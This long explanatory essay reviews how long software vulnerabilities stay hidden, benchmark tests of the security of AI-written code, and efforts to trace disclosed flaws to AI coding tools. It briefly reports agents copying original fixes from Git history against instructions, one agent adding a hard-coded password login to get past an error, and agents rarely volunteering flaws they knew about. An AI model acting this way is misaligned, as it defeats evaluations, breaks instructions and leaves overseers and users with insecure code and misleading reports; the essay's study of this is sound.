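The discovery rate depends on who is looking for bugs and with what tools. Bugs in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, lasted 4.2 years on average, while those in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, lasted 1.1 years. Qu attributes the difference to little testing of the CAN drivers and dedicated fuzzing of BPF. Lifetimes also vary by type of bug. Race conditions, which cause a failure only when two events happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average,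 while deadlocks, which tend to freeze the system, lasted 2.2 years. Concurrency flaws also had the longest mean lifetime in Alexopoulos and colleagues' much smaller Linux sample, though not by a significant margin. Qu's bug types are uncertain too, because they come from keywords in commit messages, and more than half the bugs have no known type.

Bugs fixed by the developers who introduced them had lasted 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for bugs fixed by someone else. Qu concludes that projects should encourage developers to keep maintaining their code. That may be right, but the figures would look similar if developers were no better at finding their own bugs and moved on after a year or two, leaving the older ones to others.

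### Whether the flaws run out

If developers stop adding flaws to a piece of code, and every hidden flaw has the same chance of discovery each year, the number left and the number of new reports both shrink by a constant fraction each year. This decline is called depletion. Fast depletion makes old code fairly safe without a rewrite, but a flaw missed in the first few years may well remain for decades if depletion is slow.

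Google's plan for Android depends on the number of vulnerabilities in old code falling quickly. It argued in 2024 that vulnerabilities have a half-life, so a company can reduce its total number of memory-safety vulnerabilities by writing new code in memory-safe languages, even if it leaves most of the old code alone. In its simulation, the code base doubles every six years, the average flaw lasts 2.5 years (a half-life of about 1.7 years), and developers take ten years to switch their new code to safe languages. The number of memory-safety flaws drops sharply, even though there is more unsafe code at the end than at the start.

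Android has followed the same course so far. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw increased. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages at the time. This decline is what depletion would produce, but it isn't proof, because Google was also making the old code safer in other ways during those years, and researchers may have searched it less.

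Google cites Alexopoulos and colleagues' study as evidence for the half-life, but the study doesn't fully support it. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, which is e^(1,826/1,501), or 7.4 times fewer with the shorter lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium. For both figures, it uses the lifetimes of fixed flaws as if they were the lifetimes of all flaws. If half of all flaws had those lifetimes and nobody ever found the other half, the sample of fixed flaws would look the same, but five-year-old code would have only about 1.5 times fewer flaws than new code. Google also reads the study as showing that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, which is hard to reconcile with a median lifetime of almost three years.

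The case for Rust is much less sensitive to truncation. Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow that they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The difference is 5,000-fold, though Vander Stoep describes it only as more than a thousandfold. The Rust code is young, since developers added little of it before 2023, while the C and C++ figure comes from historical data. But if the average line of Rust is two years old and its flaws surface on the 1,501-day curve, developers would have found a little under 40% of them by now, so correcting for age would multiply the Rust rate by about 2.6. The count of one could also be luck, and the expected number might be five. Even with both corrections, the Rust rate would be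 several hundred times lower. This reduction applies only to memory errors, and a Rust program can still have other flaws, such as building a database command out of a visitor's text.

Rescorla tested depletion directly by counting the vulnerabilities reported over time in single releases of four programs. These were Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. His regressions showed no significant decline in any of the four, and for Windows NT the exponential fit failed because the data were so irregular. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a release, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate were constant, the supply of flaws would be practically endless, and finding one would do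 little to reduce it.

But a failure to find a decline is weak evidence that there is none. For those of the four programs where Rescorla's exponential fit worked, the standard errors were about 70% to 95% of the estimates, so he could have missed a substantial decline. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter also doubted his dates, because the database he used often failed to record that old versions were affected. They traced vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security high priority, through its source code. Over seven and a half years, people reported 87 vulnerabilities that were already present in the first version studied. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second (the split omits one), a statistically significant decline.

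People also took at least 2.6 years to report half of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities. This is a lower bound because more may have turned up since. In the best-fitting model, expected reports fell by 53%, from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. If reports had declined exponentially, they would have fallen by 95% over the same period with the 2.5-year mean lifetime from Google's simulation, and by 84% with a mean of 1,501 days. Exponential models did not fit the OpenBSD data, possibly because some flaws were harder to find than others, so people found the easy ones early and the rest more and more slowly.

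Another possible reason is that more people were searching by the end. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully, so a constant number of reports could mean that more people were searching for fewer remaining flaws, and a falling number could mean that people had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. People who commit fixes are not necessarily the ones who search for flaws, but the result shows how easily a change in effort could be mistaken for a change in the software.

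A later study supports depletion. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. On balance, old code seems to run low on flaws that people can find, but probably more slowly than Google's half-life implies. The total number of flaws falls only if developers add new ones more slowly than people remove old ones.

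### Flaws that only a few people know

Samples of fixed flaws also leave out those that someone has found and kept secret. A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Governments and companies collect zero-days to break into other people's systems. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to one such collection for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, their 2017 study for the research organisation RAND. According to Federal Times, the collection held more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, and 40% of them were still unknown to the public. These data are censored rather than truncated, because the researchers knew about the flaws that were not yet public.

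Zero-days in the collection became public an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. The flaws themselves were older, because they had been in the code for some time before anyone found them. The Intercept (2017) adds that about a quarter of the exploits lasted ten years or more and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs became public sooner than others.

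Other people rarely found the same flaws. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that other people had found about 5.7% of a collection after one year, far below the 22% a year implied by Alexopoulos and colleagues' fixed flaws. At a constant 5.7% a year, a zero-day would last 17 years on average, not 6.9. Software upgrades probably explain part of the difference, because they sometimes disabled an exploit without anyone noticing the flaw.

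These figures can't be assumed to hold for all hidden flaws. Skilled people had turned the flaws in the collection into working exploits, and others had so far missed them, so they may be harder to find than most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and perhaps unusual, and that it shows only when a flaw became public. If a rival agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, the data would not show it. Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience a zero-day lasts closer to one year, and three at most. His firm had recently supplied one for Firefox, and browsers are among the programs people search hardest for flaws, so both accounts could be right about different software.

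## How secure AI-written code is when tested

Researchers can avoid the truncation problem by testing code as soon as a model writes it, instead of waiting for someone to discover its flaws. Published failure rates range from 44% of short coding tasks to 91% of finished applications. Much of this spread comes from differences in what testers consider a flaw and whether they count flawed functions, pull requests or whole programs.

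### What counts as insecure

The easiest way to test code is to run a static analysis tool and count every warning as a flaw, but many warnings are wrong. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 120 pieces of agent-written code that a scanner had flagged. They judged 11% vulnerable, 39% risky under particular conditions, and 50% harmless.

A working exploit is stronger evidence because it shows that an attacker could use the flaw. But testers can exploit only the flaws they find, so a count of exploited flaws is a minimum for the number of exploitable ones.

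Many benchmarks check for a single known flaw. Researchers take a vulnerability from a real project, remove the code that contained it and ask an agent to write that code again. Then they run the attack that worked on the original. If the attack works again, the agent has failed. The test is reliable for that flaw, but the new code may have other flaws that the test doesn't cover.

The count also depends on how much checking follows the first scan. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* is a report by the security company Theori, which ran its own commercial scanner on 28 applications. Agents had built 27 of them from scratch. The last was a large, mature program for running websites that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, had AI agents audit 200 web applications that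 were themselves almost entirely the work of agents. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and leaving the code to an AI.)

| Stage | Theori, 28 applications | Deng and colleagues, 200 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | 8,827 | 11,150 |
| Distinct findings | 513 | 2,125 |
| Confirmed after checking | 434 | 1,186 |

Removing duplicates accounts for 99% of Theori's drop from 8,827 findings to 434, so the drop doesn't show that scanners are nearly always wrong. Of the distinct findings, 85% passed Theori's check. Only 56% of candidates passed the check by Deng and colleagues, which was probably stricter. An AI agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless probe on the live website, and then two of the researchers had to agree that an attacker could exploit it. In a chart, Theori describes its 434 findings as proven by demonstration attacks,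 but in its list of caveats it calls them "not exploit-proven" and says that nobody ran live exploits. It seems safest to treat them as scanner findings that somebody has reviewed.

The measured rate of insecure code depends just as much on whether testers count features or whole programs. Suppose an agent writes each feature without a security flaw 80% of the time, and a typical program has twelve features. If the flaws are independent, 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, of the programs will have at least one. A tester could correctly report that 20% of the agent's features are insecure or that 93% of its programs are.

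DryRun Security, another vendor, had three agents build two applications each. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun's scanner found flaws in 26 of the 30 pull requests, or 87%. The scans reported 143 issues during development, but the six finished applications had 53 in total.

### Short coding tasks

Early tests used small pieces of code. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, on prompts designed around known types of weakness. According to Deng and colleagues, about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Because the prompts covered risky situations, this figure doesn't measure the share of all Copilot's code that was vulnerable.

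The longest current series of tests comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning software. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test in which a model completes 80 functions, each from a comment that says what the function should do. The tasks cover four programming languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Every function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompts don't mention security. Veracode checks the results with its own scanner.

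In its first report, Veracode (2025) found security flaws in 45% of cases across more than 100 models. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the rate was 44%. GPT-5.5, the best of the newly tested models, produced secure code in 68% of cases, compared with 72% for the previous year's leader (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Report Infographic*, 2026).

The flat average hides large differences between the four types of flaw:

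| Type of flaw | Secure solutions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

Veracode's headline figure depends heavily on which four types of vulnerability it picked. It would have reported about 85% of the code as secure if it had tested only for SQL injection and weak cryptography, and about 14% if it had tested only for cross-site scripting and log injection, in which a visitor's unfiltered text can forge entries in the program's log. The average can also stay flat while results for individual types move in opposite directions. In October 2025 Veracode found that models were getting better at avoiding SQL injection and weak cryptography, but apparently worse at avoiding the other two.

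The four rates in the table average 49%, and each type has the same number of tasks, so the overall rate should also be 49%. The published figure is 56%, which may cover a different set of models. This discrepancy makes a one-percentage-point change hard to interpret, but there has probably been little progress on these tasks.

### Rebuilding code that once had a flaw

Newer benchmarks give coding agents a whole repository to work in, rather than a single function to complete. Chen and colleagues started from vulnerabilities in 41 C and C++ projects. For each one, they found the commit that had introduced the flaw, restored the project to the version just before it, and asked an agent to make the same change as the original developer. A solution counted as secure if it passed the project's tests, withstood the attack on the original flaw and triggered no new scanner warnings. Nearly 5,000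 vulnerabilities yielded 105 usable tasks, mostly because Chen and colleagues kept only those where running the attack confirmed which commit had introduced the flaw.

The best combination was SWE-agent, an open-source agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of its 105 solutions, 25 (23.8%) both worked and were secure. Only 49 worked at all, so about half of the working solutions were secure. The models tested were from 2025, and later ones write working code far more often.

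The SusVibes benchmark applies a similar method to Python projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the paper that introduced it, now describes 186 tasks with 79 types of weakness. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), a study for the security vendor Endor Labs, tested newer commercial agents on an earlier set of 200 tasks. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 had the best security result, with 17.3% of its solutions both working and secure. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had the most working solutions, at 84.4%, but only 7.8% were also secure.

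Compagna concludes that about 83% of the code from the best agents contains vulnerabilities. That figure appears to be 100% minus the 17.3% of tasks in which GPT-5.4's code both worked and was secure, which would count every solution that did not work as vulnerable. GPT-5.4's code worked in 62.6% of tasks, and 72% of those working solutions were not secure. For Opus 4.6 in Cursor, 91% of the working solutions failed the security tests, yet this agent would have ranked first by working code alone.

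Some agents also cheated by copying the original fix from the repository's Git history, although the instructions prohibited looking there. SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 did this in 163 of the 200 tasks. Compagna excluded the solutions in which he detected this cheating. Tests without such a check could make agents' code look much more secure than it is.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by asking for the same functionality at three scales: filling in the missing functions, writing whole files, or rebuilding a large part of the project. They removed the Git history and cut off network access. Some of the security tests they inherited only searched the source code for certain text, so a solution could pass by adding the right comment. Their experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the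 lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and made sure the result still failed.

Six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%, and the others managed 16% to 25%. (Several members of the team work for the maker of Qwen, one of the six models, which also helped write the tests. It came out in the middle.)

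| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result for working code | Best result for working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureVibeBench (Chen and colleagues) | 105, C and C++ | 49% | 24% |
| SusVibes (Compagna's run) | 200, Python | 84% | 17% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu and colleagues) | 450, seven languages | 91% | 25% |

These rates don't apply to AI-written code in general. Every task comes from code that once contained a real vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult tasks. Agents have fewer chances to go wrong in most of the code they write. However, a solution that passes may still contain flaws the testers didn't check for.

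The agents were only partly consistent across the three scales. The best model produced working and secure code at all three for only 12% of the 150 vulnerabilities. An agent with a 25% success rate would do so for 25% of them if it always succeeded on the same vulnerabilities, and for about 1.6% (0.25³) if each attempt were independent. The actual result lies between the two, so an agent that avoids a flaw once may well write it when it meets the same problem in a different form.

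### Applications on the public internet

Deng and colleagues looked at software that people had actually put online. They searched GitHub for traces left by two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept projects in which an AI had made the first commit and had written at least 90% of the commits and of the lines. That left 9,041 applications. Of these, 984 were web applications with a working public address, and the 200 they audited are a random sample of those. (The blog article *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* gives 10,517 applications and 1,471 flaws, which come from an earlier version of the study with a threshold of 85%.)

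Audits of 200 applications confirmed at least one vulnerability in 182 of them, or 91%. They found 1,186 flaws in total, about six per application and one per 2,400 lines of code. Two thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. To check for flaws the audits might have missed, two outside researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the results, and found nothing new.

Half of the 9,041 projects in the sample went from first to last commit in under nine days, which leaves little time for anyone to review the code. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence about maintained projects where experienced developers read what an agent submits.

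Deng and colleagues also tried to work out what caused each flaw by reading the code, its comments and its commit history. They attribute 63% of the flaws to missing knowledge, mostly security requirements that the user hadn't stated and the agent didn't infer. They attribute another 23% to the agent putting a working demonstration ahead of security. In one case, an agent got round an error in the login system by adding a second login with a fixed password. In the remaining 14%, a security task was started but not finished. One live website let in anyone who typed a registered email address, because the code had only a note to add a password check.

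### Which flaws remain

Theori expected to find plenty of injection flaws, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and reports that they "barely showed up". Its own figures support this only for the small, newly built applications:

| Type of finding | 27 new applications | Rewritten website program |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion of resources | 71 | 22 |
| Users reaching data they have no right to | 22 | 66 |
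| Injection of any kind | 3 | 41 |
| All findings | 196 | 238 |

Injection makes up 17% of the findings in the rewritten program. It also makes up 17% of the flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed, making it the second most common class in their sample, and it affected 54% of the applications. The models Veracode tested failed to prevent cross-site scripting 85% of the time. These results may differ partly because Veracode judges each function on its own, while in a whole application the framework around the function often makes a visitor's text harmless before the page displays it. Theori's small applications also probably came from newer models than much of the code in Deng and colleagues' sample.

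The evidence suggests that recent models usually avoid SQL injection when they write a small program from scratch, but the claim that agents have stopped writing injection flaws is too strong. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, gives a plausible reason why models avoid SQL injection. The well-documented flaws are also the simple ones, where a single line of code shows the mistake and a single line fixes it, and a model has seen the safe version many times.

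The other common flaws are hard to spot in a single line of code. A resource exhaustion flaw, for instance, lets an attacker overload a server or run up its owner's bill by sending huge or endless requests. To prevent this, a programmer has to know how many requests the service should expect, and Wesie points out that this number often isn't in the code.

Access control depends on many parts of a program being consistent. An agent may stop one user from editing another's post, yet let the moderator of one discussion board edit a different board. In one of Deng and colleagues' applications, an agent wrote a check for valid access keys and applied it to a new group of web addresses, but left eleven older ones unprotected. DryRun found that its agents wrote rate-limiting code in every program but never connected it. All three agents also wrote proper login checks for ordinary requests to the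 game's server, but omitted them for the permanent connections that players use.

Tutorials and starter templates often contain a default secret key, which a developer should replace because anyone who knows it can forge a login. The program runs equally well with the default, so ordinary tests still pass. Default secrets left in place made up 11 of the 23 critical findings in Theori's new applications.

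Independent tests by Wu and colleagues support this pattern. The agents almost never prevented flaws that depend on a policy nobody had stated, such as who is allowed to do what. Giving an agent more steps did not help.

Theori also argues that access control breaks down as applications grow, because access control errors made up 11% of the findings in the new applications and 28% in the rewritten program. But this compares many small programs with one large one that had a different history, so size may not be the cause. In Deng and colleagues' sample, applications with more than 20,000 lines had about six times as many flaws as those with up to 5,000, but only a quarter as many per line.

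None of these tests tracks a flaw after it is written, so they can't show whether the flaws that require knowledge of the whole system also stay hidden longer. The answer probably differs by type of flaw. A pattern-based scanner has nothing to match when an access check is missing, and users who stay within their own accounts will never notice. This suggests that the flaw would last a long time, at least in a program that few people attack. A default key in a public repository is easy to find with an automated search. A crash or a large bill can reveal a missing limit on requests, possibly without an attack. The lifetimes measured for human-written code don't answer the question, because the largest studies used broad categories or C programs, which have few flaws of these kinds.

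### The comparison with human programmers

People write vulnerable code too, so a failure rate for agents means little unless we know how people would do on the same work. Most of these tests have no human baseline, as Theori acknowledges about its own. Deng and colleagues print figures alongside their own from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the risks to web applications. About 3% of applications in OWASP's data have injection flaws, compared with 54% in Deng and colleagues' sample. They rightly warn against comparing the two directly. Four AI audits per application would probably find many more flaws in human-written applications too.

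People in effect score zero on benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities, because the original developers introduced a flaw in every task. The best agent got 25 of Chen and colleagues' 105 tasks entirely right, but that doesn't make it a better programmer than those developers, since Chen and colleagues chose the tasks because a person had failed at them. If they had chosen tasks at which agents had failed, the agents would have scored zero and people would have looked better. Their design can show whether agents repeat people's mistakes, which they do only some of the time.

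Chen and colleagues also compared scanner warnings on the agents' code with warnings on the original developers' code. They found that 4.9% of the agents' solutions worked and avoided the original flaw but drew a warning that the project had not drawn before the change. The share fell to 2.6% when they excluded warnings that the developer's version also drew. They conclude that human developers introduce fewer security issues. The evidence for this is weak, because about half of the flagged code they checked was harmless, and their method, as described, counts warnings found only in the agent's version but not those found only in the developer's.

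How AI-written code compares with human-written code also depends on how people use the tools. Deng and colleagues note that developers may catch an assistant's mistakes in review, which could make the finished program as secure as one written by hand. But even if agents and people made mistakes at the same rate per line, a team that used an agent to write twice as much code would add twice as many new flaws, unless it also reviewed twice as much.

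### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

Agents often work on projects that already contain latent vulnerabilities, and they read the existing code to see how things are done. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy flaws from that code. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the code nearby.

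In one experiment, three agents wrote web services in a folder next to as many as five finished ones. The finished services were unrelated to the new one, and the prompt didn't mention them. Compared with when there were no other services, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when the finished services were insecure and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

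The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places that had once contained a memory error and had similar code elsewhere in the same project. They blanked out the code at each place and had five models fill it in, using two versions of the project. Most of the similar code was safe in one version, for instance because it checked the length of its input, and unsafe in the other. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower in the unsafe version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

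The sample was small, with twenty tasks from five projects, and Sun and colleagues picked places where there was something to copy. The 35-point difference is between a good example and a bad one, so it combines the help from the first with the harm from the second. But nothing else differed between the two versions, so the nearby code must have caused the difference. The agents copied particular patterns rather than writing worse code in general whenever the nearby code was bad. When the neighbouring web services had only flaws of types that did not apply to the new service, the effect was small and inconsistent.

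When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw they had copied in 70% of cases. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in its closing message for 12% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the 70% figure doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code.

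Telling the agents to follow the repository's style, a common instruction in practice, made the copying worse. Warning them about bugs in the existing code reduced it in the C and C++ projects, but in the web services it also made the agents copy less from good examples. A general reminder to follow good security practice helped more broadly, and when there were no other services in the folder, it substantially raised the share of secure solutions for all three agents. Many failures in tests that never mention security may therefore reflect the agents' default behavior more than their ability.

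An agent that uses flawed code as a model can produce near-copies of a latent vulnerability, much like the pair Westphal fixed in netfilter, before anyone finds the original. Each copy has its own recent commit date, so researchers studying bug lifetimes would record an old mistake as several recent ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a code base could get steadily worse in this way, but they tested only one contribution at a time.

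A flaw in an agent's code may come from the repository as much as from the model's training. When given the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw every time if similar code in the repository was mostly safe, but only 68% of the time if it was not. Developers who tested the model only in well-kept repositories would have concluded that it no longer made the mistake.

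## Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools in released software

Tests on fresh code show what agents write, but not how much of it passes review and reaches users. To measure that, researchers study public projects. They must first identify which code an AI tool wrote, and they nearly always rely on traces that the tool or its user happened to leave.

### The traces and their gaps

A commit carries the names of its author and committer and a message describing the change. Some agents add a "Co-authored-by" line with their own name to the message, and some commit from an account of their own. Other traces are weaker:

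| Trace | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author line, or a phrase such as "generated by GitHub Copilot", in the commit message | An agent took part in this commit | Anyone can add or delete it |
| An agent's account as the author | The agent submitted this commit | People may have told it exactly what to write |
| A pull request opened by an agent | The agent proposed the change | People may have added commits of their own |
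| A comment in the code naming a tool | Someone used the tool nearby | It doesn't mark where the AI-written code ends |
| An instruction file for agents, such as CLAUDE.md | The project's developers use agents | It has no link to any particular line |
| The style of the code | The code resembles AI output | Some people write like that too |

Many AI-written lines leave no trace of their origin. Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech told Infosecurity Magazine that Copilot's inline suggestions, which a programmer accepts while typing, go into the file as if the programmer had typed them. Developers can also remove the tags. Some tags disappear by accident when maintainers "squash" a pull request, merging its commits into one with a new message.

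Tags can also produce false positives. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched security fixes for agents' names and linked 498 advisories to agents. They had to discard 29 of these because the co-author was one of two people called Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a classifier that judges the code itself, so it can detect AI-written code that has no tags. The paper covers commits in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. But when AI-written code is rare, even a good classifier will be wrong about many of the pieces it flags. If AI wrote 5% of the code, and the classifier caught all of it but also flagged 1% of human-written code, about one in six flagged pieces would be human-written. Deng and colleagues used a 90% threshold for AI-written code, which makes attribution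 fairly safe but leaves out most software that people and agents write together.

### How the Vibe Security Radar works

The Vibe Security Radar is a running count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that AI tools helped introduce. Zhao and others at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) started it in May 2025. They process each case in five steps:

1. They collect advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, from the CVE list, the US government's database, GitHub and other sources.
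2. They look for the commit that fixed the flaw.
3. They run git blame on the code that the fix changed, to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. They check that commit for the signatures of about 50 AI tools, such as a co-author line, a bot's e-mail address or a marker in the message.
5. If they find one, AI agents with access to the repository and its history investigate the root cause. According to the Vibe Security Radar's own description, a model first works out what the vulnerability is and then judges whether the suspect commit caused it.

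By 24 March 2026 the team had scanned 46,831 advisories, according to Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, the project's public dashboard. Only 24% of them came with a fix, so at most about 11,200 could be traced back to a commit. Tracing with git blame remains unreliable. Using AI agents for the search helps but does not solve the problem, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026). The dashboard includes a warning that it may contain errors and omissions.

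### The counts

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2025 (seven months) | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026, to the 20th | 35 |
| Total | 74 |

The 2025 figure comes from Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, which also rates 14 of the 74 cases as critical and 25 as high in severity. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives 20 March as the date of the count, so the March figure is incomplete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March and Copilot for four. Zhao warns against reading this as a ranking, because Claude Code always leaves a signature.

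Four days later the total was 78, of which 43 were critical or high severity. It may have stayed at 78 for some time. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article written after mid-July, still gives 78 cases, with coverage to 24 March.

Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories. Zhao says its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but removed most traces of it, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

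If AI wrote the flawed code in all 300, the team missed about 14 cases in this project for every one it confirmed. But OpenClaw is not typical, since it accounts for more than a quarter of the confirmed cases. Its 280 or so unconfirmed advisories would make up between 45% and 86% of the cases that Zhao's estimate adds to the count. The range of 400 to 700 is an educated guess based largely on a few such projects.

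### Why the count rose

The count went from fewer than three cases a month in 2025 to 35 in the first 20 days of March. Part of the rise must come from AI tools writing more code. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in the month before, and that the share was still climbing.

People were also reporting far more vulnerabilities of every kind. Segal and colleagues counted at most 422 GitHub-reviewed advisories in any month of 2025, but between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. Even if AI tools had been responsible for a constant share of reported flaws, the radar's count would have at least tripled. The growth was spread over many projects, and more searching for flaws is the most likely reason.

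Tagging changed as well. A developer who switches from Copilot's inline suggestions to Claude Code goes from leaving no trace to leaving one in every commit. The radar's count would then rise even if that developer's AI-written code had no more flaws than before.

Hidden flaws also accumulate, which is another reason to expect a rise. Suppose agents start adding 100 flaws a month, and people find them at the rate implied by a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, as in Alexopoulos and colleagues' sample. After one month, people would be finding about two a month. After ten months, they would be finding about 18, because there would be more flaws to find. The rate would rise ninefold even if the agents, the amount of code they write and the effort people put into searching stayed the same.

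Given all this, the rise is very weak evidence that agents' code got worse. The radar's figures would look much the same if the code's quality had stayed constant or improved a little. The code may still have become worse, since people now let agents design whole features, and Zhao points out that an agent that builds something without a login check has made a design error rather than a slip.

### What the 4% can tell us

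Zhao concludes that the low number of vulnerabilities traced to AI, 74 of some 50,000 public ones, reflects "detection blind spots". He told The Register that, given Claude Code's share of commits, the count would otherwise mean AI-written code is orders of magnitude safer than human-written code, which he doesn't find credible.

The count would be low even without the blind spots, because most flaws disclosed in early 2026 must be in code that people wrote before agents were common. If developers had always added flaws at a steady rate, and the 1,501-day curve held, about 22% of the flaws fixed at any time would be less than a year old. If Claude Code had made 4% of all commits throughout the preceding year, with as many flaws per commit as people, it would be responsible for 4% of that 22%, or about 0.9% of the flaws being fixed. That comes to about 97 of the 11,200 traceable advisories,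 and about 400 of all 46,831.

The 78 confirmed cases and the low end of Zhao's estimate are both close to what we'd expect if AI-written code were about as flawed as human-written code. This check is rough because Claude Code's share was lower for most of the year, other tools would add cases, and a commit by an agent may be much larger than one by a person. The error could easily be a factor of three in either direction, so we can't tell from the count whether agents write safer or more dangerous code than people do.

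The dashboard is even less useful for measuring how long these flaws last. Its record is so young that it includes only flaws somebody found quickly, a problem known as right truncation. For example, it lists a flaw in an OpenClaw plugin for a chat service. An administrator could restrict the plugin to a list of approved users, but an empty list let everyone in. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. If those numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the two releases were a day apart, and the flaw was public about a month later.

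### Scans of AI-attributed code

Researchers can scan public code that has traces of AI tools for weaknesses, including ones that nobody has reported in an advisory. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot" and got 82,413 hits. After removing duplicates, documents and files in other programming languages, they had 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They excluded 586 of these because the phrase was not in a comment, often because the word "from" in it was part of an import statement, and analysed the remaining 7,117.

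CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, found at least one weakness from the CWE list in 861 files, or 12.1%. The share depended mostly on the language:

| Language | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| JavaScript | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| TypeScript | 2.5% | 7.1% |

These figures reflect an earlier way of working. More than 90% of the files credit ChatGPT, usually at a time when people copied code out of a chat window. Schreiber and Tippe also suspect that people who credit the tool in a comment are more often students or beginners. They treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first security-relevant finding was a median of 43 lines below it (mean 121), so a person may well have written the flawed lines in some files.

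A similar earlier study, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets. It covered 733 snippets, mostly from Copilot, and used several scanners, whereas Schreiber and Tippe used one. The difference between the two studies is as large as most of the differences they report between tools and languages, so neither study gives a general rate for AI-written code.

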